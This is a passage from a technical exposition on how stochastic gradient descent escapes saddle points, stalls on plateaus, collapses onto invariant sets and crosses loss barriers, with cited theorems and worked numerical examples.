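3. A run from far away converges to the saddle only if it eventually lands on that surface. If η is below 1/M, where M is the largest curvature anywhere on the loss surface, every step can run in reverse. Tracing the surface backwards through any number of steps then gives more sets of zero volume, and a random start almost surely misses them all.

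The proof requires a twice-differentiable loss, an upper bound M on its curvature, and a starting point drawn from a continuous distribution. It does not require gradient noise, and it gives no upper bound on how long the run may stay near the saddle.

Later work relaxed several of the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that are not isolated points, such as a line of saddles. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) allows learning rates up to 2/M, provided that the set of points where a step cannot be reversed has zero volume and contains no saddles. The larger range matters for neural networks because full-batch training typically runs with ηλ close to 2 in the direction of highest curvature.

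*Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) proves a similar result for a method that updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time. It assumes that the Hessian is bounded and has no zero eigenvalues at the saddles. Every slope is zero at a saddle point, so the method's randomness disappears there and the guarantee cannot depend on a random push away from that point.

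### Several saddles in a row

A run that is certain to leave a saddle point eventually may still take far too long. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can happen even from an ordinary random start.

The difficulty arises when a run meets several saddles in sequence. In a three-direction version of the worked example, the run starts with a displacement of 0.1 in each direction. At the first saddle, the loss falls along direction 1 with curvature −0.1 and rises along directions 2 and 3 with curvature 1. Once the run has moved a distance of 1 along direction 1, it reaches a second saddle, where the loss falls along direction 2. At a third saddle, the loss falls along direction 3.

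Gradient descent leaves the first saddle in about 230 steps, while the displacement along direction 2 shrinks by 10% a step, to about 3 × 10⁻¹². The run therefore reaches the second saddle almost exactly on its ridge and needs about 2,680 steps to leave. The displacement along direction 3 shrinks during both escapes, so the third saddle takes about 31,000 steps. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, the displacements along directions 2 and 3 keep fluctuating by about 0.02 until the run reaches the corresponding saddles, and the three saddles take about 210, 260 and 260 steps.

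Du and colleagues constructed a smooth function of d parameters that joins d saddle points. They proved that gradient descent from a uniformly random point in a cube needs a number of steps exponential in d to get near any minimum. Adding small random perturbations reduces the number to polynomial in d. In their simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, the time gradient descent spent at each successive saddle point grew by a constant factor without perturbations, but stayed about the same with them.

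Du and colleagues built their function to be difficult, and its minima all lie outside the region where runs start. They add that gradient descent does well on some problems with special structure, such as computing matrix square roots, where it avoids the saddles altogether. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found that two dimensions are enough for an exponential delay if the run enters an exponentially thin band around the ridge.

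### Adding noise in every direction

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved in *Escaping From Saddle Points* that SGD with extra noise gets close to a local minimum, with high probability, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of parameters. At each step, the algorithm adds a random vector of length 1 to the batch gradient. This vector is unnecessary if the batch gradients already have enough noise in every direction. The proof treats three regions separately. Where the gradient is large, a step lowers the expected loss. Once near a local minimum, the parameters stay there for a long time. Near a saddle, the noise displaces the parameters and the downward curvature amplifies the displacement, as in the worked example.

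Their conditions on the loss are restrictive. Every critical point that is not a minimum must be a strict saddle, and the loss must curve upwards in all directions at every minimum. The second condition rules out the connected valleys of minima found in overparameterised models. Even the two-parameter model with output ab violates it, because the loss has zero curvature along the curve of parameters that fit the data exactly.

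*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) removed the condition on minima and greatly improved the dependence on dimension. The method is full-batch gradient descent with occasional jumps. When the gradient is small and there has been no recent jump, the parameters move to a random point in a small surrounding ball, and ordinary descent resumes. The goal is to reach a point where the gradient is at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how quickly the Hessian changes. If ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, no curvature can be below −0.1.

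The method needs about ε⁻² steps, times a factor that grows only as the fourth power of the logarithm of d. Apart from logarithmic factors, gradient descent needs the same number of steps to find any point with a small gradient, including a saddle. The proof uses the shape of the region from which descent fails to escape, which Jin and colleagues compare to a thin pancake lying across the direction in which the function falls. If two starting points are more than a tiny distance apart along that direction, at least one lies outside the region. The region therefore has little volume, and a random jump seldom lands in it.

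The worked example suggests why the number of parameters matters so little. A random jump in d dimensions typically moves only 1/√d of its length along any one direction. With a million parameters, the push along the falling direction is therefore a thousandth of the jump. Since the escape time depends on the logarithm of the push, the smaller push adds only about 690 steps.

### The noise SGD already has

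Most practitioners do not add random vectors to their gradients, and the noise from batches is far from equal in all directions. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, therefore asked only for noise where the worked example needs it. Let u be the direction of most negative curvature at θ. Their condition is that, for some fixed number c₀ > 0 and every θ,

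mean[(u · ∇ℓᵢ(θ))²] > c₀

The condition requires single-example gradients to have a typical component along u of at least a fixed size. At a saddle the full gradient is zero, so the left side equals the noise variance along u. Elsewhere, it equals that variance plus the square of the full gradient's component along u.

Under this condition, Daneshmand and colleagues proved that SGD reaches a point with gradient at most ε and no curvature below about −ε in roughly ε⁻¹⁰ steps, regardless of the number of parameters. Unlike ordinary SGD, their algorithm periodically takes a larger step to strengthen the noise. The learning rate for the other steps must also be tiny, in proportion to ε⁵.

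They then proved that the condition on the noise holds at saddles of one class of models. Each example has an input z of length at most 1, and its loss is φ(θ · z), a function of a single weighted sum. The slope of this loss along u is φ′(θ · z)(u · z), and its curvature along u is φ″(θ · z)(u · z)². Suppose |φ″| never exceeds c|φ′|. If the curvature of the full loss along u is −κ, then

κ ≤ c · mean[|φ′(θ · z)| |u · z|] ≤ c · √mean[(φ′(θ · z)(u · z))²]

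The first inequality follows from the limit on φ″ and from |u · z| ≤ 1. The second holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square. The typical single-example slope along u is therefore at least κ/c. For a sigmoid loss c is 1, so a saddle with curvature −0.1 has single-example noise of at least 0.1 along its falling direction, the amount in the worked example.

This proof does not cover networks with several layers, so Daneshmand and colleagues tested them experimentally. For each of several networks on MNIST, they drew 30 random settings of the weights and computed the component of the single-example gradients along the direction of most negative curvature. This component stayed substantial as the networks became wider and deeper, whereas the variance of evenly spread noise along the same direction fell as 1/d. In a separate test with 40 examples and four parameters, SGD and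 full-batch gradient descent both started near a saddle point, and SGD left sooner.

The network measurements are weaker evidence than they appear because they were taken at random weights, which are not saddle points. The full gradient can be large at such weights, and the measured quantity includes it, so part of the measured value comes from ordinary slope and would vanish at a saddle.

Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) raise a different objection in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*. They argue that c₀ generally shrinks as 1/d, which brings back the dependence on dimension, and they calculate that this dependence would be as steep as d⁴. For their own theorem, they return to added noise. It gives about ε⁻⁴ steps, with only logarithmic factors in d, if the loss on each example is smooth. Otherwise, the number of steps gains a factor of d.

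| Result | Method | Main conditions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Full-batch descent, random start | Strict saddle; η below 1/M | No limit given |
| Du and colleagues | Full-batch descent, random start | A function built as a counterexample | Exponential in d |
| Ge and colleagues | SGD with noise in every direction | Strict saddles; minima curved in all directions | Polynomial in d |
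| Jin and colleagues (2017) | Full-batch descent with random jumps | Smooth gradient and Hessian | About ε⁻², times log⁴ d |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | SGD with periodic larger steps | Noise along the falling direction | About ε⁻¹⁰ |
| Jin and colleagues (2019) | SGD with added noise | Smooth loss on each example | About ε⁻⁴, times powers of log d |

All the step counts except Du and colleagues' are upper limits, and they can be very loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits in the last three rows are about 10⁴, 10¹⁰ and 10⁸ steps to rule out curvature below −0.1 when ρ = 1. The worked example took 270 steps, and reducing its noise variance a millionfold adds only about 690, so much of the dispute over c₀ may concern the proofs more than the behaviour of SGD. Daneshmand and colleagues expect that a better proof would depend less on c₀.

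### Do neural networks meet the conditions?

Gradient noise is not always present along the direction in which the loss falls. For example, the model with output ab has a strict saddle at the origin, where the gradient noise is zero. The proof for a single weighted sum does not apply to this model, because the negative curvature comes from the product of two layers. Noise that vanishes at the saddle cannot move the weights off it, so the initial weights must already be away from it. Strong noise of this kind can also keep the weights near the saddle.

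The smoothness assumption is less of an obstacle. Many of the proofs assume a single limit on curvature over the whole surface, which the ab model violates because its sharpness has no upper limit along its curve of exact fits. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) shows that SGD with added noise still escapes strict saddles efficiently without such a limit. The argument follows the run only until it leaves a small ball, so it only has to control the loss nearby.

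Random initialisation may already remove much of the need for noise. In the first table, noise saves only 20 steps for a run that starts 0.1 from the ridge. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments on phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from the magnitudes of its measurements. Gradient descent from 100 random starts reliably reached a local minimum as good as those found by a more computationally intensive method that uses the Hessian. Du and colleagues built a sequence of saddles for which a good start is not enough, but their example does not show how often such sequences occur when training real networks. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how close full-batch runs pass to the ridges of saddles late in training.

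Du and colleagues list phase retrieval, dictionary learning and matrix completion among the simpler problems where every saddle is strict. Deep networks can have saddles that are not strict. For example, if a network's output is the product abc of its three weights and the target is 1, the loss near the origin is about ½ − abc. Every second derivative is then zero at the origin, so the saddle there is degenerate.

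Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long noise-free training in very small steps takes to escape a saddle point when some layers start with weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size. If two layers start small, the escape time grows as ln(1/ε), like the time from a small displacement in the worked example. If three do, it grows as 1/ε, so making those layers' initial weights ten times smaller makes the escape take about ten times longer.

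## Long plateaus in network training

Where the loss surface is perfectly flat, the full gradient is zero and full-batch gradient descent stops. SGD still moves there if it has gradient noise, but only in a random walk. Its steps partly cancel, so n independent steps of size 0.01 typically move a parameter a distance of 0.01√n. Moving a distance of 1 therefore takes about 10,000 steps.

At the saddle in the earlier worked example, a run needed only about 270 random steps of the same size to move that far, because the curvature amplified them.

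| Task | Steps on a level surface | Steps at a saddle with curvature −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach distance 1 | 10,000 | 270 |
| Reach distance 10 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Reach distance 1 with a batch 100 times larger | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Reach distance 1 with the same noise spread over a million directions | 10,000,000,000 | 960 |

Stronger noise therefore shortens a stall in a flat region far more than a stall at a saddle. But few plateaus are exactly flat, and following a slight slope can be faster than a random walk. On the earlier plateau 1/(1 + e^θ), a random walk with steps of 0.01 would need about a million steps to get from θ = −10 to θ = 0, compared with 220,000 for full-batch descent. In neural networks, plateaus also tend to form where the noise weakens, so noise may do little to end them and can even prolong them.

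### Hidden units that are still interchangeable

A hidden unit is a simple element inside a network that combines the inputs before the output layer. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If two units have identical weights, every example gives them identical gradients. Maleknia and Sato (2026) point out in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* that the two units therefore never separate. The network then behaves like a smaller one. Units with nearly identical weights can separate, but slowly at first, and the loss barely changes in the meantime. Rawal and DeWeese trace the study of these plateaus to two 1995 papers that applied methods from statistical physics to small networks.

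The smallest standard example, which comes from Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari, has two hidden units and one input x. Its output is

v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

and its target is 2 tanh(x) − tanh(4x), so the two units must learn different things. When w₁ = w₂ = w, the output is only (v₁ + v₂) tanh(wx), which a single unit could produce. Near the best fit of this kind the gradient is tiny, although the loss is still well above zero.

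Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, trained this network on one new input per step, with a learning rate of 0.1. They adjusted the strength of the noise through the variance of the inputs. The average time to leave the region of interchangeable units was long at a variance of 0.004, shorter at intermediate values, and long again at about 0.15. At a variance of 1, about 20% of runs had still not left the region after 100,000 steps.

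The long stalls under strong noise arise in two stages. First, the slope of the loss brings w₁ and w₂ close together. Then the difference v₁ − v₂ shrinks at a rate proportional to (w₁ − w₂)². Without noise, w₁ − w₂ soon reaches zero and v₁ − v₂ stops changing, so the units keep different output weights. Noise keeps w₁ − w₂ fluctuating around zero, so its square stays positive and v₁ − v₂ continues to shrink until the units are almost identical.

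The experiment does not isolate the effect of noise, because changing the input variance also changes the loss surface. With a variance of 0.004, nearly all inputs fall where tanh is nearly linear, so separating two units would reduce the loss only slightly. The slow escape at low variance may come from a weak gradient rather than a lack of noise.

### Learning one component at a time

Small initial weights create plateaus even in a linear network, which only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence. The target is then a matrix too. The singular value decomposition splits it into components, each of which maps one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength. Let w* be the strength of one component in the target and w the strength the network has learned so far.

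With two layers and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, each component behaves like the earlier model with output ab. If the layers share the strength equally, then a = b = √w. Gradient descent changes a at the rate b(w* − ab) and b at the rate a(w* − ab), so their product changes at the rate (a² + b²)(w* − w). This gives

dw/dt = 2w(w* − w)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. From a starting value w₀, the solution is

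w(t) = w* / [1 + (w*/w₀ − 1) e^(−2w*t)]

The curve is S-shaped. While w is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2w*, but it starts so small that the loss hardly changes. Then w rises quickly and levels off at w*.

Suppose the target has components of strength 3 and 1, the network starts with both at one millionth, and η = 0.01. The network learns half of the first component after about 250 steps and half of the second after about 690. The loss starts at 5, falls to about 0.5 by step 290, stays near that value until about step 580, and then falls to zero. During the plateau, the network is close to a saddle point where it has learned the first component but not the second. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews earlier proofs that every saddle is strict in linear networks with one hidden layer.

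In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined how gradient noise affects these stages. They trained a six-layer linear network with single-pass SGD on a target with five components. SGD learned the components in the same order as noiseless gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but more slowly.

They also derived the strength of the noise along each component. For two layers and no label noise, the variance of the random change in w, per unit of t, is

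8(η/B) w²(w* − w)²

This is close to zero on the plateau, where w is small, and zero again once the network has learned the component. It peaks in between, at w = w*/2. In a six-layer network, the peak is at about 0.63w*. Label noise removes the peak if it is too strong. With two layers, the peak exists only if the standard deviation of the label noise is no more than half of w*. Measurements in a four-layer network agreed well with the predicted peaks.

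A peak in the noise therefore shows that a component has already grown substantially, and by then the plateau is over. The noise is weakest on the plateau, where it would help most, so it cannot start a component's growth as it starts the escape from an ordinary saddle.

The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and that the components do not mix, but the components did sometimes mix in the experiments. The continuous equation also does not reproduce most of the slowdown. In one comparison, a simulation of the equation took 30 units of time to learn all the components, while actual SGD took 200.

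### Weak signals in many dimensions

A plateau can also occur because a random initialisation gives almost no information about which direction to move the parameters. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies this problem for single-pass training. In its main example, each input z is a list of d random numbers, and the target is f(z · v) plus some error, for a known function f and a hidden direction v. The model's parameters θ form a vector of length 1 that estimates v, and the algorithm rescales θ to that length after each step.

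Progress depends on the correlation m = θ · v, which is 1 when the model has found the direction. A random start gives m of about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. The average loss depends only on m, and near m = 0 it has the form

constant − c mᵏ, with c > 0

The power k is the *information exponent*, the order of the lowest non-zero derivative of the average loss at m = 0. The slope that pulls the model towards v is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹, so a higher exponent means a weaker signal at the start of training.

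| Information exponent | Example of f(u) | Slope near m = 0 | Examples needed, without extra logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u, u³, the sigmoid | Constant | d |
| 2 | u² | Proportional to m | d log d |
| 3 | u³ − 3u | Proportional to m² | d² |
| k above 3 | The Hermite polynomial of degree k | Proportional to mᵏ⁻¹ | dᵏ⁻¹ |

A small change to f can change its exponent. The function u³ has an exponent of 1 because part of it behaves like a straight line. Subtracting 3u removes exactly that part, so u³ − 3u has a higher exponent. Rawal and DeWeese's escape times for deep networks apply only when the exponent is 1.

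Noise limits the learning rate η. Each step moves m by about η times the signal, plus a random error of about η. After T steps, the random errors add up to about η√T. If they are much larger than the initial correlation of 1/√d, they outweigh the signal, so η can be at most about 1/√(dT). Without noise, growth from 1/√d would take about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps when k is 3 or more. Substituting the largest allowed η and solving for T gives dᵏ⁻¹, the number in the table.

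With d = 10,000 and k = 3, the learning rate must be about 0.000001 and the run needs about 100 million examples. Training with exact gradients would take only about a million steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and fewer at a higher rate. The noise does not help to begin the search, since the random initialisation already gives a small correlation.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these thresholds are sharp up to logarithmic factors, and that nearly all the data goes into the initial search when k is 2 or more. In simulations with d = 3,000 and random starts, they used 300,000 examples for u² and 90 million for u³ − 3u. When runs began with m = 0.5, they converged within 1.5 million examples for both functions.

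Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, studied a higher learning rate, proportional to 1/d, and let the length of θ vary. At this rate, m stays at zero in the limit of large d, apart from fluctuations of about 1/√d. For an exponent of 3 or more, these fluctuations always return towards zero once the length of θ has settled. Noise keeps adding length to θ in random directions, and the gradient of the loss offsets this by shrinking θ. The shrinking also reduces the small component of θ along v, which the noise does not replenish on average.

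When the exponent is 2, the signal can outweigh the shrinkage. For f(u) = u², it does so at every learning rate for which the length of θ settles, if the variance of the label noise is at most 4. If the variance is higher, the correlation returns to zero only in a narrow range of high learning rates.

### How noise can hold training at a saddle

Suppose each step multiplies a parameter by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average over many runs grows by 5% a step. A typical run, however, has about as many increases as decreases, and each pair of one increase and one decrease multiplies the parameter by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 steps, the median is about 0.005 times the starting value, while a few enormous values raise the average to about 130 times the starting value. Only 14% of runs are above their starting value after 100 steps, and about one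 in 7,000 after 1,000 steps.

SGD can behave this way at a saddle where the noise vanishes. Let the loss on example i be hᵢθ²/2, with hᵢ = −5 for half the examples and hᵢ = 4 for the rest. The average curvature is −0.5, so the loss falls on both sides of θ = 0. With a batch of one, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηhᵢ, which is 1.5 or 0.6 when η = 0.1. Full-batch descent moves θ away from zero by 5% a step, but SGD typically brings it back towards zero.

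Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved the exact condition for this kind of one-dimensional motion. SGD converges to the saddle, with a probability that approaches 1, if and only if

meanᵢ [ln |1 − ηhᵢ|] < 0

In the example, the condition holds for learning rates between 0.05 and about 0.34. At lower rates the noise is too weak to keep the parameter at the saddle, and at higher rates the steps overshoot so far that the parameter escapes. A larger batch weakens the trap by averaging the curvatures.

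| Learning rate | Batch size | Growth of the average, per step | Typical growth, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5% | −5.1% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5% | −0.2% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.025 | 1 | 1.25% | 0.6% |

The last two rows show that noise slows the typical run even without trapping it. This may explain part of the slowdown that Corlouer and colleagues measured.

The proofs of quick escape from strict saddles do not apply here, because the noise shrinks in proportion to θ. The average of θ², the usual measure of escape, is also misleading. In the example with η = 0.1 and B = 1, it grows by about 30% a step, which suggests rapid escape, even though nearly every run converges to the saddle. An earlier paper, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021), constructed losses for which SGD converges to a local maximum or takes arbitrarily long to leave a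 saddle.

Ziyin and colleagues apply their theory to the saddle at the origin of the model with output ab. If half of the targets are 1 and half are −0.9, the best value of ab is their average, 0.05. Near the origin, each single-example step with learning rate η multiplies a + b by either 1 + η or 1 − 0.9η. The product of these factors is below 1 whenever η is above about 0.11. At such learning rates, the average target is too small compared with the variation between examples, so both weights typically shrink to zero and the model learns nothing.

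They also compared two saddles in a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Runs began to escape immediately from the saddle where noise was present. The other saddle was created by interchangeable units, and the noise vanishes there, so runs began to escape only after a long delay.

### Stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, extended this idea from single points to whole regions of parameter space. An *invariant set* is a set of parameter values that SGD can never leave once it is inside, whichever batches it draws. They studied two kinds:

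- In one, a hidden unit has only zero weights, both incoming and outgoing, so it has vanished from the network. This set is invariant if the unit's output is zero when its input is zero.
- In the other, two units in the same layer have identical weights. A layer of 512 units contains about 131,000 such pairs.

Training inside either set amounts to training a smaller network. Chen and colleagues use "stochastic collapse" for the process in which noise draws SGD towards such a set. If only one direction leads away from the set, the set attracts SGD in their continuous approximation when

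λ + (η/2B) · Var(hᵢ) > 0

where λ is the average curvature in that direction and Var(hᵢ) is the variance of the curvature between examples. The set can therefore attract SGD even if λ is negative and the loss falls on the way out. For the example with curvatures of −5 and 4 and a batch of one, this gives a threshold of η = 0.049, close to the exact value of 0.05.

The condition is harder to meet when many directions lead away from the set, because sideways random moves also increase the distance from it. If the noise is equally strong in all these directions and proportional to the distance, it typically moves the weights toward the set when there is one such direction, has no net effect when there are two, and moves them away when there are three or more. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) gives a similar limit, beyond which the slope of the loss or weight decay (steady shrinking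 of the weights) must pull the weights inward. A hidden unit can have thousands of weights, but real gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions, so only experiments can show how often collapse occurs.

Chen and colleagues looked for identical and vanished units in two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They counted two units as identical if the distance between their weights was within 10% of the size of the weights, and a unit as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer. After training, many layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, as the theory predicts. Batch size had no such simple effect, although in the theory it matters as much as the learning rate, so noise may not be the whole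 explanation.

#### The claimed benefit to generalisation

Chen and colleagues argue that collapse improves generalisation by preventing the network from learning weak patterns that are mostly error in the data. Their model is a two-layer linear network that learns from a simpler linear network with noisy outputs. Each component follows the S-shaped equation from before, with added noise of amplitude ζ that is proportional to w. A component typically shrinks to zero if

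w* < ηζ²/2

The network therefore never learns the weakest components while the learning rate is high. When the learning rate drops, the threshold drops too, and some of these components can start to grow. But they start very close to zero, and the longer the learning rate stayed high, the longer they take to appear. Strong components reflect the true pattern more than the errors, so in simulations the noisier runs had lower test loss after the drop.

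This selection of strong components depends on the form of the noise. Chen and colleagues give ζ the same value for every component, as label noise would. In Corlouer and colleagues' formula without label noise, the random changes in a small w are proportional to both w and w*. Weak components then have weaker noise, so the noise does not preferentially remove them.

To test the theory on real networks, Chen and colleagues trained them with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 at different times. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but runs that stayed at the high rate longer reached higher test accuracy after the drop in learning rate and had fewer independent units. This fits the theory, but a long phase at a high learning rate could also improve accuracy in other ways. A stronger test would be to prevent the units from merging and check whether the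 improvement disappears.

Collapse may also be harmful if training continues on new data. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) connects attraction to invariant sets with loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things.

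## Escaping a minimum by crossing a barrier

A small push can start the escape from a saddle point, but full-batch gradient descent returns to a local minimum after the same push. SGD can leave the minimum only if the random noise in its gradients carries it over the surrounding barrier. In the standard theory this always happens eventually, but the average wait grows exponentially as the noise gets weaker.

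In the earlier one-dimensional example, (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ, a run must climb 0.72 from the shallow minimum to cross the barrier, against a slope of up to 1.24.

### The cost of a climb

Hendrik Kramers worked out the standard escape law in 1940, for particles shaken by heat. The calculation applies to SGD if the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. The continuous equation for SGD then becomes dθ = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW, with an effective temperature

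T = ησ²/(2B)

To climb at speed v against a slope L′, the noise must supply a push of v + L′. For Gaussian noise, the probability of a whole path is roughly

exp[−(1/4T) ∫ (v + L′)² dt]

A faster climb needs larger pushes, but for less time. The most likely climb balances the two at v = L′, which is ordinary descent run backwards. The integral then equals 4ΔL, where ΔL is the height of the barrier, so the probability is about exp(−ΔL/T). This estimate does not depend on the barrier's width, because a wider barrier of the same height has a gentler slope.

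Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, give the full law in many dimensions:

mean escape time ≈ (2π/κ) · √(|det H_b| / det H_a) · exp(ΔL/T)

H_a is the Hessian at the minimum, H_b is the Hessian at the saddle point on top of the barrier, and −κ is the only negative eigenvalue of H_b. Time is the number of steps multiplied by η. In the one-dimensional example, the factor in front of the exponential is about 1.2, or 120 steps at η = 0.01. The table assumes that the barrier is 10 times the effective temperature at a batch size of 64.

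| Batch size | ΔL/T | exp(ΔL/T) | Mean steps to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20 | 490 million | 58 billion |
| 64 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.6 million |
| 32 | 5 | 150 | 18,000 |

Halving the batch from 64 to 32 makes escape about 150 times faster, and doubling it makes escape 22,000 times slower. In the earlier saddle example, a batch 100 times larger less than doubled the escape time. In the barrier example, the typical gradient error at a batch size of 64 is 3.8, three times the steepest slope on the climb, but escape still takes millions of steps on average because most of the errors cancel.

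The law assumes that the noise is weak compared with the barrier and that the run settles in the basin before escaping, so the last row is only a rough guide. It also assumes an isolated minimum with positive curvature in every direction. In an overparameterised network, many curvatures are zero, so det H_a is zero and the formula gives infinity.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, replace the determinant with a measure of volume. Suppose the region around the minimum with loss below s has a volume that shrinks like sᶜ as s falls. With d parameters, the mean escape time is then proportional to T^(c − d/2) · exp(ΔL/T), sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. An ordinary minimum has c = d/2. Each flat dimension of a smooth valley floor lowers c by ½, which multiplies the mean escape time by about 1/√T, or 10 at T = 0.01. A broad valley of exact fits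 therefore takes longer to escape than an isolated minimum behind the same barrier. The proof assumes noise of constant strength, whereas SGD has no noise at an exact fit.

### What the diffusion model leaves out

The continuous equation keeps the mean and covariance of each SGD step. It leaves out the finite step size, all other features of the noise distribution, and the dependence between batches in the same epoch.

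*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) showed that if many runs of SGD and many solutions of the equation start from the same place, the averages of smooth functions of the parameters stay close. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) describes the classical guarantee as holding over any finite time interval. Such a guarantee is hard to apply to escape, because the time to escape grows exponentially as η shrinks and eventually exceeds any fixed interval. An error proportional to η can also hide an event whose probability is far smaller than η.

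Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, point out that the proofs also need unrealistically small learning rates. To test the equation at ordinary learning rates, they replaced each SGD step with l smaller steps of size η/l. The total noise stays the same only if each small step has l times the variance. They achieved this by combining the gradients of two independent batches with the weights

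(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

For l = 4 these are 1.82 and −0.82. They add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to 4. With l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it approaches the continuous equation. Li and colleagues proved this convergence without assuming Gaussian noise.

On image-recognition tasks, test accuracy stayed the same as l increased. Full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise of matching covariance reached roughly 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as SGD. The equation can fail, however. Li and colleagues showed that, for networks with normalisation layers, it can hold only if the full gradient is small compared with the noise once training has settled.

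These tests compare the typical results of training, and a model that predicts those accurately can still be badly wrong about rare climbs. Suppose the gradient error in the one-dimensional example is always +1 or −1, and η = 0.1. Where the slope is steeper than 1, every step leads back towards the minimum, so SGD can never cross the barrier. But the continuous equation with the same variance gives a mean escape time of about 20 million steps.

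When steps are large, the stochastic differential equation instead overestimates the escape time. In a quadratic bowl with curvature λ, Gaussian noise and ηλ = 1, the parameter settles with twice the variance that the equation gives. This halves the exponent in the escape time, so a wait of order e²⁰ becomes one of order e¹⁰. *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD* (2024) finds that existing equations do not fully capture escape even on quadratic losses, and adds the Hessian to both the drift and the noise term to reduce the error.

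### Noise that follows the curvature

Kramers' law gives little support to the idea that SGD leaves sharp minima for flat ones. If two minima in one dimension have equal barriers and one has ten times the curvature of the other, the run stays only about three times longer in the flatter one. A slightly higher barrier around the sharper minimum would outweigh that difference.

Real gradient noise is stronger in steep directions. According to Li and colleagues, Zhanxing Zhu and co-authors argued in 2018 that noise aligned with the Hessian helps SGD escape sharp minima. This agrees with the earlier calculation that aligned noise raises the expected loss far more than evenly spread noise of the same total variance.

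Xie and colleagues turned the idea into an escape law. They assume that the batch noise has covariance H/B near a minimum. Along the escape direction, where the curvature is λ, the effective temperature is then ηλ/(2B), so a sharp minimum is "hotter" than a flat one. Their result is

mean escape time ≈ (2π/κ) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/λ + (1 − s)/κ)]

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature at the minimum has moved into the exponent. Take η = 0.01, B = 10, a barrier of 0.01, κ = 1 and s = ½. The exponent is 11 for a minimum with curvature 10 and 20 for one with curvature 1, so the run stays about 8,000 times longer in the flatter minimum.

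Xie and colleagues tested the formula on neural networks and on a standard test function with several minima. Escapes took between 50 and 100,000 steps. On the test function, the measured escape times depended on curvature, batch size and learning rate as predicted, with a correlation above 0.99.

The law assumes that Σ is proportional to H, which is disputed. If the exponent γ were 1.5 instead of 1, the preference for flat minima would be stronger, so this error would not reverse the result. A more serious problem is that the formula gives a finite escape time even from an exact fit, which SGD cannot leave.

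### Noise that fades with the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, removed this difficulty for squared loss. They used a batch covariance of 2L · H_a/B, which shrinks as the loss falls. This changing noise strength makes the equation hard to solve, so they replaced time with a variable that increases at a rate proportional to the loss. In this new time variable, the noise has constant strength and the parameters descend log L instead of L.

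The barrier on the new surface is log L_b − log L_a, where L_a is the loss at the minimum and L_b the loss at the top. The escape time therefore depends on the ratio of the two losses:

mean escape time ≈ (2π/√(λκ)) · (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηλ) + 1 − n/2)

Here n is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum. The derivation treats all other directions as flat and free of noise. If B/(ηλ) = 20 and n = 2, a climb from a loss of 1 to 1.1 multiplies the escape time by about 7, while a climb of the same height from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies it by about a million. The escape time goes to infinity as L_a approaches zero, as it should.

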